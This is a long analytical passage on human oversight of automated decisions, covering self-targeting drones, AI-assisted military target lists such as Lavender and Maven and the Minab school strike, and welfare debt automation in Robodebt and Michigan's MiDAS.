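Testing can show how often the software picks the wrong object, but showing that mistakes are rare takes many tests. After 300 independent trials without an error, an army can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, 1,000 launches would produce about ten wrong choices. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and the enemy will try to change those conditions. In Zaporizhzhia, people have already propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition.

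The remaining human decision is whether to launch. A pilot can judge one attack on one object with its surroundings in view, but a commander who launches a drone that selects its own targets approves every attack it might make within its limits. The commander therefore has to weigh the possible harm to civilians from all of those attacks in advance. This is reasonable for a stretch of open sea with one warship in it, but very hard to do responsibly for a city.

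Designers also have to decide what a drone does if it finds no target or loses its way. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its intended limits to end the attack or request new input from an operator. Without a link, it can only end the attack. But a drone carrying explosives still has to come down, and some of the Russian test drones landed in Zaporizhzhia without exploding.

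### The case for autonomy

Fedorov's main argument is that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible because this saves soldiers' lives. The argument is strong for a country that is short of soldiers and did not start the war. He estimates that drones already cause about 95% of Russian casualties along the front, so drone pilots do some of the army's most important work while the enemy hunts them.

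Autonomy could sometimes protect civilians too. Some experts told Kramer that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons, because a shell or an unguided bomb falls without any check on what is below it. Even an imperfect check by software before a strike could be better than none. A piloted drone that loses its signal over a town may crash anywhere, while one with onboard guidance can continue to its intended target.

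The argument for letting drones choose their own targets is most convincing for defence against other drones. The Cipher Brief points out that when many arrive at once, waiting for a person to approve each interception may lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors act. The targets are also machines, and the area is known. A wrong interception can still be dangerous, since debris falls and friendly aircraft may be nearby, but a missed drone may kill civilians.

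Civilians may be safer if an army uses these drones in place of artillery, but they may be in more danger if the drones are cheap enough to send into places the army would never have shelled, even though each weapon is more accurate. There is also little evidence that the drones are militarily effective. The ten used at Chasiv Yar hit two or three targets. One academic concluded from this that keeping people in the loop works better, though a single early test is not enough to establish that.

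Small Wars Journal describes the risk of escalation between two armies that have both automated their responses. One side's system reacts to the other's within seconds, so a false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before either commander knows. Spain's protective relays caused a similar chain of reactions without an enemy.

### American policy

Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human input. It does not require a human in the loop for every attack, although many people believe the United States has such a rule. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited the directive for the view that a human operator has always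 been in the loop.

Under the procedure, senior officials review such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that testing has been realistic and that the weapon operates only within its intended area and time frame. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A drone that searches for targets without a radio link would need both reviews, unless the deputy secretary waived them for an urgent military need.

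Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had gone through the process (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

The directive's 2023 wording may already be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, which made it due in early September. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a new targeting doctrine, approved by the Pentagon in April, which states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The same doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon acted against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract terms that kept its models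 out of fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls the Pentagon's action coercive.

### The talks in Geneva

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. An army may not attack civilians with any weapon, and it has to take precautions to spare them. Governments disagree about whether to add rules for autonomous weapons, and have discussed the question for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

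The ICRC wants a binding agreement that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot predict well enough. The agreement would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed limiting their targets and the area, duration and scale of their use, allowing them only where civilians are absent, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene.

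Under these rules, the ban on targeting people would cover the Chasiv Yar drones. The Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for objects, so that ban would not cover it, but the restriction on use near civilians would. Octopus could probably remain in use, with conditions. A drone without a radio link could hardly meet the supervision requirement, so armies that want such drones because they resist jamming would find the proposal hard to accept.

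The United States and Russia oppose a binding agreement. States that share their position argue that existing law is sufficient, and Small Wars Journal adds that the major powers want to keep their flexibility and military advantage. The journal recommends that Washington pursue common standards for testing and accountability, because adversaries might ignore a total ban. That concern is fair, but adversaries might ignore voluntary standards just as easily.

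In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Before the convention's review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that without a mandate to negotiate, talks would stall while armies continued to deploy the weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

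The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend two years, until 2028, developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC said in a statement that the conference had missed an opportunity.

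States will find it difficult to check whether others comply with whatever the experts produce. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, so governments may not agree on which weapons a rule covers. A software update could also turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one without changing how it looks. Controlling the hardware would help little, because versions of the Jetson Orin start at $249 and are widely available from resellers. A drone without a link also leaves no operator's log or video. Ukrainian investigators could read the code from Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted it.

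## AI-assisted target lists: approval at high speed

Armies use AI decision-support systems that propose targets and leave officers to decide whether to attack them. Unlike strikes by drones that select their own targets, each of these strikes needs a person's approval, so formally there is always a human in the loop. Israel has used such a system in Gaza and the United States has used one against Iran, and both militaries say that people make the decisions. Whether those people could have stopped a mistaken strike depends on what they knew, how long they had and whether they were free to refuse.

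### From data to strike

The American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search drone and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user can pick one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Staff used to need eight or nine separate programs for this. Language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English.

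Some targets start as yellow boxes, but fixed sites such as naval bases come from a database that analysts have built up over years. The military calls the steps from there to an attack the "kill chain". *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, lists the people who traditionally take part.

| Step | Who or what does it | Mistake a person could catch |
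|---|---|---|
| Recording | Analysts describe a site, or software labels an object | A wrong label or an outdated entry |
| Proposing | Staff use Maven to combine the data and draw up a list | Sources that contradict each other |
| Examining | Imagery specialists and target planners study the site | Signs of civilian use, such as a playground |
| Legal review | Lawyers assess whether the attack is permissible | A civilian object, or excessive danger to people nearby |
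| Approving | A commander weighs the evidence and the precautions | Thin evidence or missing precautions |
| Launching | A crew fires the weapon | A late change, if anyone tells the crew about it |

The later steps rely heavily on the first. If the file describes a building as a naval headquarters, the lawyer assesses the attack on that basis.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call described Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had been using to identify people to kill (Fortune, 2024). Their account relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with such systems, according to Progressive Hub, which republished it.

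The AI system Lavender marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. Longreads (2024) quotes the central claim of +972's article, that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had selected someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer described human staff as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. +972 also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the IDF confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions.

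Accounts from six people with first-hand knowledge are good evidence about a secret programme, though outsiders can't tell how typical the 20-second approvals were. The IDF's reply doesn't contradict these accounts, since an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

What the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, five of whom are women. An officer who checks only that the target is male catches those five errors and approves the other 95. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, coverage is 100% and detection is 5%. Spending ten minutes on each target would give the same result if the officer still checked only their sex. To catch the rest, the army would have had to require officers to look at the evidence against each person.

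### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, while AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

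At 1,000 targets a day, one target comes up for approval every 86 seconds on average, but each can get a longer review if reviewers work in parallel, like the agents who answer robotaxis. If each review takes ten minutes, that rate requires about seven reviewers on duty at all times (41.7 targets an hour × 1/6 of an hour).

| Review per target | Work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on duty, day and night | Eight-hour shifts |
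|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, for part of the day | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 | 250 |

Seven reviewers is a small number for a war, so the pace doesn't prove that the review was nominal. But the calculation assumes that reviewers can share the work. If one commander had to approve every target, spending ten minutes on each would take almost seven days without sleep.

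The 86 seconds also measure how fast the missiles and bombs arrived, and much of the review took place before the strikes. Central Command keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, reports that staff reassessed and cleared more than 1,000 targets in the few days before the war, work that had previously taken weeks or months. If they had five days, a two-hour review of each target would have needed only 17 people on duty at any time.

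The pace also slowed after the first day. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or an average of one every four minutes. But fewer of the later targets can have had years of preparation.

Having too few staff could still have made the review inadequate. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. If 20 people split 1,000 targets and spent ten minutes on each, the review would take all of them more than eight hours, with no time for other work. An army that uses the software to cut staff may have too few people left to check the software's output.

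There is a good argument that the Pentagon's Maven project should improve review. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was its founding director, says that staff used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Software that assembles the data could leave most of that time for checking, provided that commanders don't use the time saved to strike more targets.

### The school in Minab

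On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the building and grounds of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll higher, at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

American responsibility for the strike is well established, though the government has not officially admitted it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. By July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, which the US government disputes. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past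 November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the full report until after the elections at the earliest.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

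That entry went into Maven with the others, and Maven listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. About three dozen people were involved before the first missile was launched. Lawyers checked whether the target was permissible. The commander had to judge whether the intelligence and the precautions for civilians were sufficient, and answered yes to both. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing a New York Times report, adds that the planners had used seven-year-old satellite images in which the school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, and the Pentagon's report may explain the discrepancy.

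If each of 36 people had independently had a 10% chance of noticing the mistake, all of them would have missed it only about 2% of the time (0.9 to the power of 36). But they were not independent, because they trusted the same database entry, and many had no duty to question it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly argues that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared current satellite photos with older ones. Their review of the most important question, whether the building was still military, was nominal because they lacked the information to answer it.

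Most of the people likely to ask that question were gone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that "a handful" of the posts were later refilled for the Iran campaign. No one on the team reviewed Minab, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such a review was customary but not required, and the officials could not tell whether it would have saved the school.

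The Pentagon has not officially disclosed what part AI played. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven helped to identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Other officials told The New York Times in March that the error probably had nothing to do with new technology.

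These accounts can be combined. People created the false entry and failed to correct it, and the software passed it on. If staff believed the software was also checking the entry, they had less reason to check it themselves. The software could have had this effect even while working as designed. It remains unknown whether an AI ranking moved the school up the list, or whether the site would have been on any list for that day.

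The time pressure was largely a choice. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially in a war that a country starts when it wants to. The school was a fixed site, so Central Command could have waited for a new photograph.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

An air defence crew often can't delay its decision on whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

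The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, so it appeared to threaten the crew themselves. They had about a minute to veto the launch. The British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Part of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had no direct access to the wider picture of what was in the air. They also received no valid identification signal from the plane. If they had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because the plane was changing course.

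It would be unfair to blame the crew for accepting the system's classification. They had almost no other information to check it against, and if the missile had been real, hesitating could have killed them. Engineers, commanders and instructors can do more beforehand, by testing the classification rules, connecting the battery to its neighbours, and training crews on false alarms as well as real attacks.

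### Minimum review times and certification

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems. The group argues that without a few seconds to process the situation, an operator would approve attacks without evaluating them.

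The proposal concerns weapons that attack by themselves, so it would not apply to target lists, and its defensive exemption would probably cover the Patriot. It still shows how hard it is to choose a minimum review time, because the 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets were four times as long as the proposed minimum. The staffing figures show that a longer minimum would be feasible for planned strikes, and it would prevent the most rushed approvals. But an officer can wait out a timer without opening the file. Requiring a recent image and a fresh check of each planned target's classification would be more useful than any minimum time, and it would lengthen the reviews that need to be longer.

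Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes that systems be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to show, among other things, that a system is robust and that people can oversee it. They would also document its training data, known failures and suitable uses. This documentation could have corrected the expectation that Maven would catch stale intelligence, if the supplier had stated clearly that Maven did not do so and the staff had read it.

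Certification is less useful when conditions or software change after purchase. A model that recognises vehicles in pictures of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different, so testing it for one region reveals little about how it would perform in a war elsewhere. Suppliers also keep adding functions to software like Maven. Most importantly, a certificate covers the program but not the data, and the known error at Minab was in the data.

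### Better interfaces

A screen could show the date of the latest image beside each target, list every source that conflicts with the target's classification, and keep the approve button locked until the reviewer has opened the evidence. It could also prompt the reviewer for her own judgment before showing the software's recommendation, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for coding agents.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that automatically re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions have already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

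This is sensible because people are bad at tedious work like comparing thousands of records with recent photographs. But the check can only find contradictions in data it can reach, and the 2019 note about the school was in a separate system. Staff who once wrongly assumed that Maven checked the intelligence will now be partly right, which may make them less careful about what it still misses. Central Command could test this by adding a few obviously civilian sites to practice lists and counting how many its reviewers reject. Reviewers would also need to know that removing a target from a real list won't harm their careers.

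### Suppliers' limits on use

The company that sells the AI can also set conditions on its use. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and its July 2025 contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In renegotiations in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that the contract drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

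The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and CSIS describes the early results as mixed.

Hegseth holds that no contractor may dictate how the military uses its weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. His position has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a supplier that withdrew mid-war could endanger soldiers. But the developer often knows best where its model is unreliable, and allowing "any lawful use" leaves the military to decide what is lawful, in programmes that outsiders can't see.

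Anthropic had some leverage because its models were hard to replace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had depended on a single AI vendor, could not easily switch to another, and would never depend on just one again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their models on classified networks, so a limit that only one supplier insists on lasts only about until the department can connect another supplier's models.

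The restriction on autonomous weapons would also have made little difference to target lists. Reports differ on how much Claude did in Iran. The Washington Examiner relays a Washington Post account in which Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, while The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Under either description, a person approved each strike, so the weapons were not fully autonomous and the contract allowed the use. To rule out review in name only, a contract would have to specify what the reviewer must see and do. The supplier would also need a way to check that this happened, which a military is unlikely to grant on a classified network.

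## Robodebt: welfare debts raised without human review

In 2016, Australia's welfare agency automated its debt collection under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Software calculated how much the agency had supposedly overpaid people and issued demands for repayment. An officer had to approve each strike on the American target lists, but the agency intended Robodebt to run without an official approving each debt. Recipients had to prove the software wrong.

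The government removed officials from the process to save money. It expected A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from Robodebt, and the forecast depended on keeping staff out. Speed was not the reason, since some of the earnings in question were five years old and another month of checking would have hurt nobody.

### From checking files to averaging income

Australia pays income support fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. The law bases their entitlement on their actual income in that fortnight, so that someone who loses a job in March gets help that month. Employers report wages to the tax office, often as a single figure for the whole year.

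The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had compared these two sets of records for years. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, described the old process in its 2023 report (overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Each year, staff picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give more detail. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

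Under Robodebt the discrepancy itself became the evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out the procedure:

1. Take the person's annual income from the tax office.
2. Divide it evenly across the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight.
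4. Where the average is higher, invite the person to show that she did not under-report.
5. If she fails to show this, demand repayment of the benefit she would not have received on the average income.

In practice, the software often averaged income over the period of employment the employer had stated, and that period could also be wrong. The department usually added a 10% penalty. It recovered the debt by deducting it from current benefits, taking tax refunds or using debt collectors.

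The department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

### A false debt of A$5,525

A hypothetical fruit picker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only when she has no work, and truthfully reports zero income each time. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, she can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area), and each dollar above that reduces her benefit by 50 cents (the taper).

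Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which is an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

benefit reduction on the average income = 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425

false debt = 13 × 425 = A$5,525

| | Each working fortnight | Each workless fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received, correctly | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit implied by the average | A$175 | A$175 |
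| Debt raised | A$0 | A$425 |

She received A$7,800 over the year and was entitled to all of it, but the software bills her for 71% of it. The penalty brings the total to A$6,077.50.

The average also implies that she should have received A$175 in each working fortnight, or A$2,275 in total. But the procedure checked only for overpayments, so it did not subtract apparent underpayments from the debt.

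The department had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, often after the recipient had agreed that the figure matched her real income. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, pointed out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

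The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have been enough to stop anyone from treating an average as proof of a debt.

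### Leaving the check to the recipient

Checking each debt before it became final was left to the recipient, who was badly placed to do it. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, while the reviews went back about five years. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Staff designing the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people towards a website that sometimes failed.

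Many people never saw the letter because the department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. In two 2015 pilots covering 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond. When someone did not respond, the software used their averaged income.

People who responded could also be given a false debt. The website showed them their employer's figure for the year and asked them to confirm it. The fruit picker would have confirmed the A$26,000 because it was correct, and nobody would have warned her that the software would spread it over the weeks when she had no work. According to the department's figures, by 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

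About 80% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt. Those debts could be wrong, especially where the person had never replied. The 20% error rate that critics cited publicly counted only the cases in which the process found no debt.

The demands frightened people who had little money. Two young men died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and their mothers gave evidence to the royal commission. The commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

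### Why the errors lasted

Robodebt's errors appeared as hundreds of thousands of separate disputes, each of which could look like one person with poor records, whereas everyone in Spain knew about the blackout at once. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. That is an average of around A$4,070 each, a frightening sum for someone on benefits but too small to justify an expensive lawsuit. The notices didn't explain the calculation, so people who suspected a mistake had trouble finding it.

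Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. In March 2017 one of its members ruled that averaging income was not enough evidence of a debt. The department corrected the individual cases, did not appeal, and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level, so people who appealed later could not easily learn that others had won with the same argument.

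People inside and close to the government also raised the alarm, as the Attorney-General's Department recounts.

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, doubt that averaging complies with it | The proposal reaches Cabinet without any mention of averaging |
| 2015 | Most people in the pilots do not respond | Managers stop a briefing for the head of Human Services |
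| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, tells her managers and then the head of the department that the process misses necessary information | The head of the department fails to engage with her concerns |
| 2017 | The consultancy PwC drafts a critical report | The department never takes delivery of it |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |

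The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had perhaps the best opportunity to end the scheme when he opened an investigation in early 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then falsely told him that changes to the scheme had resolved the lawyers' concern. In April he reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers cited his report against critics from then on, so the failed review gave the scheme a defence it would otherwise have lacked.

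In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people. It did not refer the two for prosecution because key admissions they made to the investigators are inadmissible in a criminal court.

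After bad publicity in early 2017, the minister put a person back into the process by requiring a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This reduced the automation but kept the averaging rule, so an officer who applied it without error would still have billed the fruit picker for A$5,525. Over the scheme's last three financial years, the department used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

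### Refunds and settlements

Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. Its lawyers also recommended asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady. In November, the government stopped raising debts solely on averages. It also settled with Amato, and the court declared that her averaged income could not establish a debt.

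In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money and cancel what people still owed. The royal commission counted A$746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people, while the court put the amount recovered at A$751 million. A class action settlement added about A$112 million, which the government paid out in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Lawyers for the class action appealed against that settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay more. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland put the new compensation at A$475 million, which would make it the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million. The difference is up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million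 for administration, according to Austaxpolicy's *Government settles robodebt class action appeal*. The agreement was subject to the court's approval, and late registration for a share closed on 15 May 2026.

The two rounds of compensation total A$587 million, on top of the refunds. The government left staff out of the scheme to save money, but the scheme has cost it these amounts plus the wages of the temporary workers it had to hire when the website failed to handle most cases.

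### MiDAS and the error rate with staff involved

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud, a more serious accusation than owing a debt. The state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

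Fraud findings also brought in revenue, which gave the agency less reason to look for false accusations. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes an agency fund that consisted mostly of fraud fines and grew from US$3.1 million in 2011 to US$155 million.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had reviewed some of these cases and found 93% of them wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to cases the computer decided. According to Government Technology, the agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people through computer decisions. It was also reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part, which had a lower, "though still significant", error rate.

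The lower rate isn't a reliable measure of how much human review helps, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. Suppose that before anyone looks, 93% of the flags are wrong when the accused person doesn't reply and 50% are wrong when she does. If the computer decides the first group and staff approve every case in the second without reading it, the findings with staff involvement will be wrong much less often, even though the staff changed nothing. If staff instead received the most confusing cases, the comparison would understate how much their review helped.

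"Some human involvement" can also mean anything from a full investigation to a single click. Staff may have deferred to the software when they saw that it had flagged someone. The error rate among findings also leaves out people whom staff cleared before the agency accused them. A fair test would randomly assign flagged cases either to staff or to a decision without staff review, then have independent reviewers judge both groups. The experiment with Claude Code's testers allowed a clearer comparison because people and software judged the same commands.

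The figures do support the narrower conclusion that the kind of staff involvement Michigan had was not enough to make its fraud findings reliable, and that nearly all of the fully automated findings were false.

In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. A state audit the following spring found that the agency still needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Those affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

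### Automated penalties after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. On automation, it called for a consistent legal framework, a clear route to review, and a plain explanation of how each system works. It also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Expert access to the rules would have been particularly useful against Robodebt, because an expert in welfare law could see within minutes what is wrong with dividing annual income by 26.

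While the commission was still hearing evidence, another Australian welfare system was making unlawful decisions. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or don't apply for enough jobs, first with demerit points and eventually by cancelling their payments. A 2022 change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut someone off. But iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the departments did not add this decision to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically.

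Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* reports 964 of these cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes the problem in its subtitle as "when the law is changed but the system isn't". InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* says the Ombudsman found the cancellations "contrary to the law" and possibly catastrophic for vulnerable people. The employment department had also failed to develop a safeguard the legislation required for automated decisions.

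The cancellations had far fewer victims than Robodebt, and this time the Ombudsman reached the right conclusion, but more than two years passed before they stopped. Parliament had added a step where a person should decide, but the software skipped it, so no official had a decision to make. Checking a small sample of cancellations against the new law could have exposed the mistake within weeks.

### AI in American benefit programmes

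American states are giving AI more of this work. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reported in June 2026 that Florida lawmakers had budgeted for an AI system to check eligibility for food assistance, and that New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

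These uses carry different risks. A form that is easier to fill in may prevent mistakes, while a wrong eligibility decision can take away someone's food or medical care. The pressure to automate decisions will grow in 2027, when Medicaid and food assistance adopt stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often. More frequent checks also make it more likely that someone will lose benefits over a small discrepancy between two records.

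Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care Medicaid recipients could have, and thousands of people lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that it had not projected how large the cuts would be and that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Without that understanding, officials could not have recognised a wrong result, however many cases they reviewed.

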